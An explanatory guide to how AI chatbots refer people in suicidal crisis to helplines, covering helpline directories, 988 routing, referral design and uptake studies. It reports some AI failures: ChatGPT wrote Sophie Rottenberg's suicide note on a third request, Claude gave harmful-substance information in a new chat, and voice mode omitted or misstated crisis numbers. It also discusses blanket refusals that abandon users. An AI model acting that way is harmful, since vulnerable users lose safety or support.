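**Numbers fixed in a prompt** can go out of date, but they suit a product with users in one or two countries if someone is responsible for checking them. Even when a number stays the same, the service behind it can change. 988 used to offer a specialised option for LGBTQ+ callers, but WTOP's *Reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by Calling 988* (2025) reports that the government ended it on 17 July 2025. A prompt that still promises this option misdirects callers. Separate services such as the Trevor Project, for young people, and Trans Lifeline remain available.

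In August 2025, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to refer American and British users to services in their own countries. It relied on Find A Helpline for other countries and was starting to add local services in Europe. This leaves fewer details in the model that can go out of date, but people outside the US and UK have to search a website before they can contact anyone.

A directory leaves the checking to people who do it all the time. ThroughLine, which runs Find A Helpline, lists more than 1,500 services, according to its *For Trust & Safety Teams*. To count as a helpline, a service must be free, confidential and available without an appointment, and a human must answer. ThroughLine scores each candidate on a nine-point scale and admits those that pass at least the seventh stage.

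ThroughLine's staff then get the details from the helpline itself and repeat this regularly. ThroughLine's *FAQ's*, from an older version of its documentation, gives the interval as nine months. Between those rounds, the company tests selected phone numbers, text numbers and links, and makes corrections when helplines report changes. This is much better than recall, but if a helpline cuts its hours without telling anyone, the directory could list the wrong hours for months. ThroughLine also asks services to agree to standards such as being non-judgemental and respecting callers' choices, though agreeing does not prove that a service meets them.

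ThroughLine has claimed that half of the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. It sells an alternative to those websites, so the figure should be treated with some caution. A deployer can check a directory by testing a sample of entries in the countries where it has the most users. It should test by email where possible to avoid taking up counsellors' time.

A company can link to a version of the directory, embed it as a widget, or query it through an API and design its own screen. The first two can be ready within 48 hours. The API needs more work and has some traps:

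- It returns services for whichever country the product requests. If the product has guessed the wrong country, the user gets an accurate list for somewhere else.
- The free test version covers only the United States and New Zealand, according to ThroughLine's *API Overview*. A referral that works in testing may never have handled a country with one service or none.
- It rejects requests above a daily limit. The product should keep a recent copy of the data, so that a busy day does not leave someone looking at an empty screen.

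A small developer that wants to build Find Helpline's public site into its app should get an agreement first, because the site's *Terms of Use* permit personal but not commercial use.

A directory also has to supply every crisis service the user is shown. Ash's model kept recommending 988 to Hart while the pop-up beside it showed British services. Claude's banner now lists services based on the user's location, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, but a system separate from the model produces the banner. Any company that separates the two should give the model the same directory results or tell it not to give numbers itself.

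### Places with little or no service

Some countries have no crisis helpline for a directory to list. ThroughLine covers 178 countries, so at least 15 of the UN's 193 members have no helpline listed there. Small countries are the least likely to have one. By ThroughLine's count, only a quarter of those with under a million people do. Poorer countries often lack the money and trained staff to run one.

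A service listed for the user's country may be closed when the user needs it, or may not handle the user's problem. Anthropic tells Claude's users that most helplines operate around the clock, which implies that some do not. A product should compare a service's opening hours with the current time where the service is, and if the line is closed, say when it opens (for example, "opens at 9 am"). It should also check what the service is for, because a country's only entry might be a domestic abuse line or a line for children.

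Even if a helpline is free, the phone company may charge for the call, and a person with no credit on a prepaid phone may be unable to call at all. A phone-only line is also little use to a deaf user or to someone whose family could overhear, though many services offer text or online chat. Golden recommended showing a small number of local options with links for phone, text and chat. In some countries only one of these will be available, and the product should say so before the user starts looking for the others.

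The law can be another obstacle. ThroughLine reports legal restrictions on suicide in up to 52 countries and says they are one reason some countries have no helpline. That figure is an upper limit, and not every restriction makes attempting suicide a crime. Where it is a crime, a user may reasonably fear that asking for help will involve the police. A referral written for London could put someone in such a country at risk, for example by telling them to call a police number or by promising confidentiality that the local service can't guarantee.

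For these countries, a deployer should ask local clinicians or the helpline what happens after a call, and have the chatbot tell users only what the deployer has confirmed. The chatbot should still tell anyone whose life is in immediate danger to get medical help, and give the ambulance number where it differs from the police number. It can also suggest contacting a doctor or someone the user trusts. Companies that operate across borders may face conflicting national laws on these points.

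### How 988 finds a local centre

In the United States the product needs only one number, because the 988 network routes callers locally. Counsellors can bring in an interpreter for callers who speak neither English nor Spanish. *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, from Northwest Human Services, one of the network's local centres, reports that interpretation is available in more than 240 additional languages.

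The 988 hotline used to route callers by the area code of their phone number. A student in Los Angeles with an Ohio number would reach a counsellor in Ohio, who could listen but probably wouldn't know of a clinic near the student. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, addressed this for calls. Its *Third Report and Order* requires mobile companies to supply an approximate location from the mobile network, and smaller companies have until 14 December 2026 to comply. The change did not cover specialist services such as the veterans' line, according to *FCC adopts geo-routing requirements for the 988 Hotline*, a summary by NACo, the US association of counties.

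The network already routed most calls by location when the FCC (2025) approved a similar rule for texts that July, but it still routed texts by area code. The largest mobile companies have until April 2027, 18 months from 16 October 2025, to comply. Until then, the student may reach California by calling and Ohio by texting. This matters for chatbots because their users may well prefer to type. Chatbots can still offer the text option, since the counsellor in Ohio can help with the next few hours, but a user who wants a local clinic may do better to call.

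The location data is too coarse to identify the phone's exact position, or even the mast it is using, so a counsellor still cannot use it to send an ambulance.

All of this applies inside the United States. An American in Paris who dials 988 will not reach the US line. The Military Health System's *988* lists separate full-length numbers for the military community overseas. Moody Air Force Base's *Veterans Crisis Line* warns that people calling from abroad need the US country code and may pay international charges even for a toll-free number. It also mentions online chat for people who can't get through by phone. A chatbot should normally direct a civilian abroad to the local service first, and should not offer 988 to someone overseas just because their account is American.

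### A traveller with one daytime line

Suppose Lucía, who lives in Madrid, is visiting a small country with a single crisis line. The line takes phone calls from 9 am to 5 pm, in the local language and English. At 11 pm she tells a chatbot in Spanish that she wishes she were dead. When it asks, she says she has no plan and has not harmed herself.

Her phone is roaming, so her IP address points to Spain, as do her account and her language. Only the phone's clock disagrees. A product that counted these signals as votes would choose Spain and might give her a short national number that does not work where she is. A better one notices the mismatch and asks in Spanish which country she is in now. It then goes through the options in this order:

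1. **The local emergency number**, if her life is in immediate danger. For Lucía this can sit lower on the screen, but it should move to the top if she mentions a plan and the means to carry it out. The product has to look the number up, because 112 works in much of Europe but not everywhere.
2. **A local crisis line that is open now**, in a language she speaks. Its staff know the nearby services and can arrange help most easily. Tonight there isn't one, so the product shows the daytime line as an option for tomorrow, with its opening time and languages.
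3. **A Spanish-language crisis service that accepts people abroad**, by online chat or WhatsApp. This avoids the cost of an international call and lets her use her own language. The deployer has to confirm in advance that the service accepts people in other countries. Its counsellors may also struggle to send help across a border.
4. **The same kind of service by phone**, using the full international number and a warning about the cost.
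5. **Someone nearby**, such as a person she is travelling with, or the emergency department of a local hospital if she feels less safe as the night goes on.
6. **Something to use while she waits.** Claude's users can make a short safety plan with a free tool from the non-profit Koko, which takes about five minutes and is available in Spanish. Anthropic says that it does not replace crisis support, so it belongs at the end of the list.

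The order of the middle options is debatable. If Lucía speaks good English, an English-language chat that is open now may be better than an expensive call in Spanish. If she is travelling with her sister, waking her sister may be better than either. The chatbot can ask "Is anyone with you?" and move that option up if the answer is yes.

Lucía shouldn't have to read all six. The first screen might offer the Spanish chat, a button for messaging her sister, and the emergency number. If the chat is full, the product should automatically show the next option so she doesn't have to start the search again. In a country with no crisis line, the same list works without the second option.

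## Showing the referral and continuing the conversation

Once a product has found a service that is open, it has to show that service to someone who may be frightened, ashamed or barely awake. Its designers choose what to show, when to show it, how to word it, and whether the chatbot keeps talking afterwards. They have little direct evidence to go on. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, concluded that the effect of chatbots' responses on clinical outcomes still needs study. For now, designers depend mostly on clinicians' judgement, companies' own tests and a few well-documented conversations.

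### What users see in the main products

ChatGPT shows a small message, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", when OpenAI's systems detect possible distress. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ThroughLine supplies helplines for the user's location, and the user can reach them with one click. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the page the user is viewing can also trigger the message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ChatGPT also shows local crisis services when it refuses a request for instructions on suicide or self-harm.

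Claude's banner offers helplines and a safety plan, and the user can dismiss it. It also appears for people who ask how to help someone else. Under Anthropic's published protocol, Americans can call or text 988 or text Crisis Text Line, while people elsewhere get ThroughLine's listings for their region. Anthropic also consulted ThroughLine on how to respond to a crisis with empathy. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment by a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that testers could call or text 988 without leaving the app.

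Koko's safety plan tool takes the user through the plan one step at a time. Anthropic advises users to make the plan when they feel a little steadier. Neither Koko nor the helplines can see what the user has told Claude.

Google redesigned Gemini's referral in April 2026. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line or open its website. Once the panel appears, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

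Meta AI gives teenagers crisis helplines and encourages them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports that the company asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to review replies to hundreds of prompts. The company is using their comments to make Meta AI acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid shutting the conversation down too abruptly.

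Companies have published less about what users of the other products see. Microsoft (2026) tells Copilot users to seek professional help for suicidal thoughts and says they can use Copilot to find nearby crisis services. The law firm Morgan & Morgan reports on its web page *Microsoft Copilot Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that Microsoft also uses classifiers to detect a possible crisis, and that Copilot may then respond with supportive language and crisis services. Grok also shares crisis services, but Saltz and Leibowicz note reports that it does so inconsistently.

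By 2024, certain phrases on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, triggered a pop-up that pointed to the US national crisis line, according to Futurism. The company later told Stephanie Hepburn, who edits the crisis-care publication CrisisTalk, that it works with ThroughLine and Koko. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn reports that it took her several clicks to get from a chat to those services. Users may give up at each extra screen, so a builder should count the taps between a user's message and a call to a crisis line.

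ThroughLine also supplies Pi, Inflection AI's chatbot, as described in the company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025). An outdated entry in ThroughLine's directory could therefore mislead users of at least four products, though one correction could fix it for all of them.

A referral that works on screen can still fail in other parts of a product. When Hepburn used explicit suicidal language in ChatGPT's voice mode, which then ran on GPT-4o, it offered no crisis service. When she asked whether it should, it gave her the old ten-digit number, though the text version consistently gave her 988. Someone talking with the phone in their pocket can't see a banner, so voice mode has to say the number aloud, and the company has to test voice mode separately.

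Usage limits can also block a crisis referral. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes a 2025 test in which she told Claude that she was suicidal and needed help immediately. She had used up her messages, so the app showed a notice to wait until 1 pm or switch to another model. A referral should still appear when the user has run out of messages or the model is down, which requires storing a basic version outside the model.

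### When to refer and how often

If a user says they intend to die, the product should show a crisis line immediately. If the message is vaguer, such as "I can't do this any more", it's usually better to ask what they mean first. A banner can show the number at once while the chatbot's reply responds to what the person wrote. Without a banner, the reply has to do both. It should begin with the emergency number if someone's life is in immediate danger, and otherwise with a sentence that acknowledges what the person wrote.

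Requests for information need a less direct offer of help. A student who wants suicide statistics for an essay probably doesn't need a hotline number, but may have a personal reason for choosing the subject. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the standing instructions that the model received in Claude's app in September. Under these instructions, Claude should end its answer by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support, but should not list services unless the user asks. This takes one sentence and gives the student a chance to ask for help.

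Claude's banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after it is shown, while Gemini's option stays visible. The pause avoids nagging someone who has already declined help, but it could also hide the banner when they need it. Suppose Ruth dismisses the banner at one in the morning and writes twenty minutes later that she has decided to act tonight. The banner won't return until about three, so until then only the model's reply can direct her to help. A deployer that adopts a pause should let a more serious alert override it.

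A small button that stays on the screen seems the better design. It doesn't interrupt, and Ruth can use it if she changes her mind without having to ask. Its main weakness is that people stop noticing things that never move. The chatbot should therefore mention the crisis line again when something changes, such as when:

- Ruth reveals a plan or says she is about to act;
- she gives a reason for not calling that the chatbot can answer;
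- she has tried the line and couldn't get through.

Repeating the same sentence after every message would probably teach her to skip it.

An AI system can lose context when a user opens a new chat. Common Sense Media's testers told Claude they were having suicidal thoughts, and it refused to give them information about harmful substances. When they asked again in a new chat, it answered. OpenAI tries to prevent this with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. These notes can also make a referral less clumsy. If Ruth said yesterday that she was too nervous to phone, today's reply can start with the text option.

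### What to offer and how to describe it

A product has to decide separately how many services to show and how many ways to contact each. Gemini's panel gives four ways to reach a crisis line, so someone who can't speak aloud can text. Four different crisis lines would force the user to compare organisations they know nothing about. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce one chatbot's reply that listed 988, a British number, Crisis Text Line, a line for LGBTQ young people and an international directory, then suggested relatives, doctors and spiritual leaders. Each suggestion is defensible, but the user has to choose among them all. The first screen needs only one suitable service, with two or three ways to reach it and a link to the rest.

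Another reply in their collection had the opposite fault. It refused the request in one sentence and gave only the web address of an international suicide prevention association, which left the user to search for a service.

For teenagers, the first suggestion may need to be a person they know. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to encourage them to find trusted support offline, and to urge them to contact emergency or crisis services when the risk is imminent. That order makes sense if the trusted adult is safe to talk to. A parent may be part of the problem, so a chatbot should ask "Is there an adult you'd feel safe telling?" before suggesting a parent.

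#### Confidentiality and the police

988 and Samaritans both make exceptions to confidentiality, so reassuring people who fear forced hospitalisation that the call is confidential can mislead them. The long reply with the British number described its services as "free, confidential, and available 24/7", without mentioning the exceptions. A caller who relied on that promise and then found police at the door would have good reason never to call again.

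Anthropic instructs Claude not to make categorical claims about confidentiality or the involvement of authorities, because both depend on the circumstances. That rules out false promises, but saying nothing does not address a user's fears about either. Anthropic and OpenAI both explain on their help pages that helplines make exceptions to confidentiality when someone is in immediate danger, and that the responder will usually try to work with the caller first. Few people in a crisis will open a help page, so the chatbot should be able to tell them this itself.

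For 988, the AI system could say, "They may send help if they think your life is in immediate danger, but that happens on very few calls. You can ask about it before you tell them anything." A deployer should check how the local service works before reusing this wording in another country.

Users may also wonder who can see the chat. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not send conversations to crisis lines. The chatbot can tell users this, and explain that they will therefore have to describe everything again. It shouldn't promise that nobody will read the chat, because some companies have staff who review flagged conversations.

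#### Nerves and bad experiences

A referral can also tell people how to begin the call. OpenAI suggests that nervous callers start with "I've never done this before. Can you help?" Anthropic suggests "I'm feeling nervous about this call." These lines are useful because callers don't have to explain what is wrong, and the counsellor will ask the next question.

Someone who has had a bad experience with a crisis line needs a different reply. If Ruth says a counsellor once hung up on her, cheerfully repeating the number would suggest that she hadn't been heard, but agreeing that crisis lines are useless would be worse. Anthropic tells Claude to acknowledge what happened without dwelling on it, avoid predicting that the next attempt will go the same way, and keep offering help. Claude might suggest that she text this time or try a different service.

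### The referral Sophie Rottenberg received

Sophie Rottenberg, an American public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. In the months before, she had used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, and had used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later gave NPR the chat log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted it.

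The 988 number was easy to miss. Rottenberg had told ChatGPT that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery. It praised her courage in saying so, then gave her a six-step plan. The number came at the end of the second step, after advice to see a therapist, consider medication, identify triggers and list coping strategies. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it was bullet points. Anthropic now tells Claude not to use formatting in emotional conversations, on the grounds that formatting makes the tone more formal.

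Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said ChatGPT was responding to Rottenberg's request and not necessarily to her state of mind. A shorter list would not have solved that problem. Whiteside would have started by asking what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came, and what had happened just before it. She also thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, and helped her find a way to. The same reply told Rottenberg what belongs in a safety plan but left her to write it alone. Koko's step-by-step tool takes less effort for someone who is exhausted.

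Holly Wilcox, who directs the suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person, and that chatbots don't provide that connection.

People close to Rottenberg knew something was wrong. Reiley told Hepburn that her daughter had called her parents in December 2024 and said she had considered suicide, then persuaded them that the moment had passed. A chatbot could have helped her write two sentences telling them it hadn't passed. Nobody can know whether that, or a clearer referral, would have changed what happened.

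### Whether to keep talking

Reiley believes ChatGPT was a "release valve" that made it easier for her daughter to keep her secret instead of confiding in someone. If typing to a chatbot relieves enough of the pressure to tell someone, a kind, patient chatbot could delay users in seeking the human help it recommends. This is a mother's inference from one case, but it is plausible. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists among companies' unsolved problems that some users would rather talk to an AI than accept a handoff.

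Chatbots can lengthen the delay by asking follow-up questions. Common Sense Media found that Claude asked them in the vast majority of exchanges, including sensitive ones when it should have been getting the user to human help quickly. A longer conversation also gives safeguards more chances to fail. ChatGPT twice refused to write Rottenberg's suicide note, but wrote it the third time she asked.

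Some organisations therefore want firm limits. The Jed Foundation, a US charity for young people's mental health, says in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* that systems should interrupt any conversation involving methods of self-harm, including role play, and redirect the user to real-world help. Character.AI went further and decided to end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November 2025, whether or not they were in distress, according to K-12 Dive.

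The first reason to continue the conversation is how a sudden stop might feel to the user. Speaking to Hepburn, John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, described the usual chatbot response as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". A person who already feels like a burden could easily take this as confirmation. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation may amount to abandoning someone in a crisis, and so be harmful in itself. They also describe a study by Santos and colleagues in which four mental health professionals defined five things a safe reply should do. One was to invite the person to keep talking, and few of the six models tested did so consistently.

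A blanket refusal also turns away people who aren't in danger. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* quotes Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University, who said that cautious lawyers might want chatbots to refuse any question containing the word "suicide", but "that's not what we want".

Most of the large companies now favour continuing the conversation after showing a referral. Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should remain supportive, on the grounds that feeling heard and less isolated helps people through a crisis. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a space where people can process their feelings and get encouragement to reach out to others. Google seems to have changed its policy. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz summarised it as sending users to crisis services without continuing the conversation, but the panel Google introduced in April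 stays on screen while the conversation continues.

Continuing the conversation is the better default. Ending the chat cannot make Ruth call anyone, and she can open a new chat or a less careful chatbot within seconds. Crisis lines are sometimes busy, and if the chat is still open, the chatbot can suggest texting or help her start a safety plan while she waits. But continuing is only better if the model can be trusted with the rest of the conversation.

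In late 2025, Anthropic tested how its models respond to distressed users, including whether they asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated conversations, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, released earlier the same year. In a harder test, the models took over real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded well in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself, but the gap between the two models is large enough to matter.

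Newer models do not always handle these conversations better. Anthropic found some regressions in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and says it largely fixed them by changing the instructions in its own app. A deployer that uses a model through the API writes its own instructions, so it may not get the fix. If the deployer's tests show that the model can't hold a safe conversation, the deployer should switch to a small set of fixed replies once a crisis is clear, and keep the crisis line on screen.

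A chatbot that continues should also narrow what it talks about:

- It should refuse dangerous requests without ending the conversation. "I won't write that note, but I do want to know what's happened tonight" turns down the request and stays with the person.
- It should drop any role play. A character who comforts Ruth gives her another reason to stay in the story.
- It should avoid simply echoing despair. Anthropic warns Claude against reflecting painful feelings back in a way that amplifies them.
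- It should keep bringing the conversation back to tonight's safety and to who else could know.
- It should let her go. If Ruth says she is about to call, the right answer is "Good, call now", with no further question.

General wellbeing features need checking against the same list. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use, which is sensible advice for most people but could seem like a polite dismissal to someone who has just said she wants to die.

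### Two replies to the same message

Suppose Ruth, who is in the United States, writes: "I don't want to be alive any more. I know I should call someone but I wouldn't know what to say." Each of the first two columns of this table is a complete invented reply that reads from top to bottom.

| Reply that recites a number | Reply that prepares her to call | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
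| "I'm sorry you're feeling this way." | "I'm sorry. You've said you don't want to be alive, and I'm taking that seriously." | The first would suit a bad day at work. The second names what she disclosed, so she knows she has been understood. |
| (Nothing) | "Have you hurt yourself, or are you about to? If so, call 911 now." | Someone who needs an ambulance should not spend time on a crisis line's menu. |
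| "If you are having thoughts of suicide, please contact the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline." | "If not, please call or text 988 tonight." | The "if" in the first ignores that she has just said so. The second gives her two ways to make contact and a time to do it. |
| "It is free, confidential and available 24/7." | "You'll get a short menu or a few automatic questions first. Then a counsellor will ask you about suicide, and that's normal." | The first makes a promise with exceptions. The second means that neither the recording nor the question will take her by surprise. |
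| (Nothing) | "You don't need to explain it well. You could just read them what you wrote to me." | This answers the reason she gave for not calling. She has already written her opening line. |
| "I am unable to discuss this further." | "Would you rather call or text? I can stay here until someone answers." | The first closes the conversation. The second asks a question to which both answers lead to a person. |

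The longer reply runs to about 90 words, which is a lot to read on a phone at one in the morning, and Rottenberg's case shows how easily useful advice gets lost. A builder could send the first three lines, and the rest after the user answers. If the product has a button for 988, the reply can refer to it instead of giving the number.

It also leaves out the police, because Ruth hasn't mentioned them and raising the subject could give her a new worry. If she asks whether someone will turn up at her door, or hesitates without explaining why, the chatbot should answer honestly about emergency services. If she says no to both calling and texting, it should ask what puts her off and whether there is someone she could wake.

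## How many people act on a referral

Uptake is the share of people shown a referral who then contact the service. Published estimates range from under 1% to nearly half, mostly because researchers counted different actions in different groups. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials, neither of which involved a general-purpose chatbot. The evidence about chatbot users comes from their own accounts rather than records of who called.

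### Two trials of barrier-reduction messages

Some people who see a crisis line's number have a particular reason for not using it. In a barrier-reduction message, users are prompted to give that reason and shown a response to it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, reports a test of this approach on Koko. In 2017, Koko was an anonymous app where users, aged about 18 on average, helped one another with stressful situations. The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Classifiers, with human moderators for the less certain cases, then flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, and these users made up the trial.

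All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services for their country and problem. The control group then carried on using the app as usual. The app asked the other group how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" carried on too, so that nothing delayed them. The rest saw a menu of five common reasons for not contacting a service, and tapping one brought up a reply of a few sentences. People who feared a visit from the police, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. The National Council puts the figure for 988 at under 2%, so a product that reuses this message should not copy the number.

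Some hours later, the app asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41%) answered, and of those, 48.9% of the message group and 39.8% of the control group said yes. If none of the people who didn't answer had tried a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. On that more cautious count, about 23 people would have to go through the new version for one more of them to try a service.

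Even the lower figures may be too high because they rely on self-reports. The researchers could not identify the service used by about two in five of the people who reported using one. Only about 5% of respondents in each group named a suicide hotline, while 14% of the control group and 19% of the message group named Crisis Text Line. Oddly, 41% of the people who had told the app it was wrong to flag them later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had been hiding a real crisis, but some people may also have counted opening a link as "trying" a service. Morris co-founded Koko, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

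The trial also shows that people who say they are unlikely to use a service may still use one. In the message group, only 22% of those who answered the follow-up had said they were very likely to use a service, and 69% of that 22% later reported doing so. Among those who had said they were not likely to, 43% also reported using one. This further supports keeping the crisis line on screen.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar message on the website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national crisis line. About 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of them score as having severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line.

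In late 2022 the researchers enrolled 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to make contact. Everyone chose their main reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read the site's general advice, and the other half read a message that addressed their reason, with quotes from someone who had sought help and from two counsellors. At the end, everyone saw two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

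Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the tailored-message group pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of the general-advice group. The tailored message made people rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the line later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but because the line is anonymous, nobody could check whether they did. Slightly more people dropped out of the tailored version (40% against 34%), possibly because it gave them more to read.

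#### Why the results differ

In the Dutch trial, both groups had to think about why they would not call and then read some advice, whereas Koko's control group got only the list of services. If the benefit comes from being asked about those reasons rather than from reading the advice, it would show up in Koko's trial but not in the Dutch one. Koko's data offer some support for this, since neither which reasons people explored nor how many they read about made a detectable difference to whether they used a service.

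The trials also measured different things. Counting clicks at the end of a short test misses anyone who calls the next morning. A survey hours later can include those people, but it can also include people who falsely report calling to please the app. In the Dutch trial, the message changed people's stated intentions but not their behavior, which makes Koko's self-reported gain harder to trust.

The Dutch participants may also have been harder to persuade. They were already on a crisis line's website but had not contacted the line, and the researchers had excluded those who were very likely to. The participants' most common reason for not contacting the line was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko's researchers had left a similar reason off their menu because they could not know whether a user was wrong about being in danger and did not want to seem dismissive.

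The results may be closer than they look. The Dutch trial's margin of error runs from a loss of around nine percentage points to a benefit of roughly four, and that benefit would be about the same as Koko's cautious estimate. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

A barrier-reduction message is still worth trying in a chatbot because it takes little effort to add. It should be short and come after the contact details, so that it never delays someone who is ready to call. A builder can hope for at most a few more contacts per hundred users.

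The two buttons at the end of the Dutch test may also be worth copying. About a third of the people in each group who finished chose the helpline. Counting every dropout as a refusal lowers the shares to 20% and 24%, still at least twice the share of ordinary test-takers who open the contact page. Trial participants had volunteered and may have been more willing than ordinary test-takers, so this is only weak evidence for ending a referral with a direct choice, such as whether to call or text.

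### Notices on search engines and social media

Search engines were showing crisis line numbers long before chatbots did. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined anonymous Bing and Google searches from 2016 and 2017 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Among people who clicked on a helpline notice, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a difference that could easily be chance. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google showed notices and Bing did not, there was no significant difference between the two search engines in how often users searched again.

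This is weak evidence about uptake, because someone who dials the number on the screen leaves no trace in the search data, and someone who gets help may still search again. The study does offer some evidence that the notices did not drive people towards harmful pages.

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) counted calls to a crisis line that came from a Google advert. For 16 days in 2019, the advert appeared when people in the United States searched for suicide-related terms. It led to a page with a link to the national crisis line. Google showed the advert 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times and called 101 times, so 0.6% of showings led to a call.

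This is the lowest estimate of uptake in this literature and the hardest to interpret. The rate among people in danger was probably higher, because one person could see the advert several times and some of the searchers were presumably students, journalists or worried friends. But there was no control group, so some callers might have found the number anyway. Google may already have been showing a free crisis line banner above the advert. Onie and colleagues cite reports that such banners raised calls to the US line by 10% in some instances, which suggests that a notice can increase calls even if it has no visible effect on searches.

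A later search advertising campaign in Australia showed that the people who most need help may be the least likely to click. People clicked on the advert in 3.5% of searches that explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.3% of searches for help.

Social media companies also show hotlines automatically when someone searches for or posts about suicide. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of an alternative for young people, a single-session intervention, or brief programme designed to help in one sitting. Later researchers have cited this trial as evidence that few people use a hotline that appears regardless of their situation. Any fixed banner has this weakness, but a chatbot can partly avoid it by using what the user has just said.

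*Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a French trial comparing professional help over social media with giving young people a list of resources. The trial may show how much human contact adds.

### Prompting the same people repeatedly

A chatbot may refer the same user many times, but most of these studies tested a single referral. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, adapted Koko's approach for repeated use. They recruited 74 US adults with suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. Whenever someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot appeared on their phone, at most once a day. It checked that they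 were distressed, offered crisis services, asked what might stop them using one, and responded to the answer.

The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and responded to it 87% of the time. An hour after each response, they received a follow-up survey on whether they had used a service. Nobody reported using one in the 165 completed follow-ups. A separate daily survey recorded one call to a crisis line during the study.

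Real uptake could still be above zero, because with about 35 people, a true rate of up to roughly 8% could produce no contacts by chance. An hour is a short time to decide to call, and the threshold was low enough to include people with little immediate intent. The researchers also paid participants for completing surveys, which may have increased their engagement with the tool.

Still, the participants had serious and repeated suicidal thoughts, and 46 of the 74 had attempted suicide. A third had called a crisis line before, and those callers rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. ResourceBot's messages didn't change, so people who had rejected them saw much the same ones the next day.

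### What chatbot users report

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 US adults to describe a time they turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. The study recruited them in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of the non-profit Mental Health America. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT. Nobody reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to.

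One respondent wrote that they "kept getting frustrated because it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". They went to sleep without calling. Repeating a referral can therefore make someone feel worse, but one account isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Yet 60% of respondents took another constructive step after the conversation. Some 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested. The techniques may have helped, but they didn't put anyone in touch with another person, so 38% reached a human. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through the night until they could call their regular therapist.

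It would be a mistake to read "none of 53" as an uptake rate of 0%:

- Ajmani and colleagues did not report how many of the 53 had received a referral, so there is no proper denominator.
- Only four described active suicidal thoughts. Most had turned to the chatbot after a conflict or loss, because an existing condition had got worse, or because life had become overwhelming. A crisis line may not have been the obvious next step for them.
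- They chose to answer a long survey about using AI in a crisis, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. More than half had never tried a helpline. People who saw a number, called it and forgot about the chatbot would be less likely to take part.
- They described one memorable occasion from memory, and the researchers did not see the chats.

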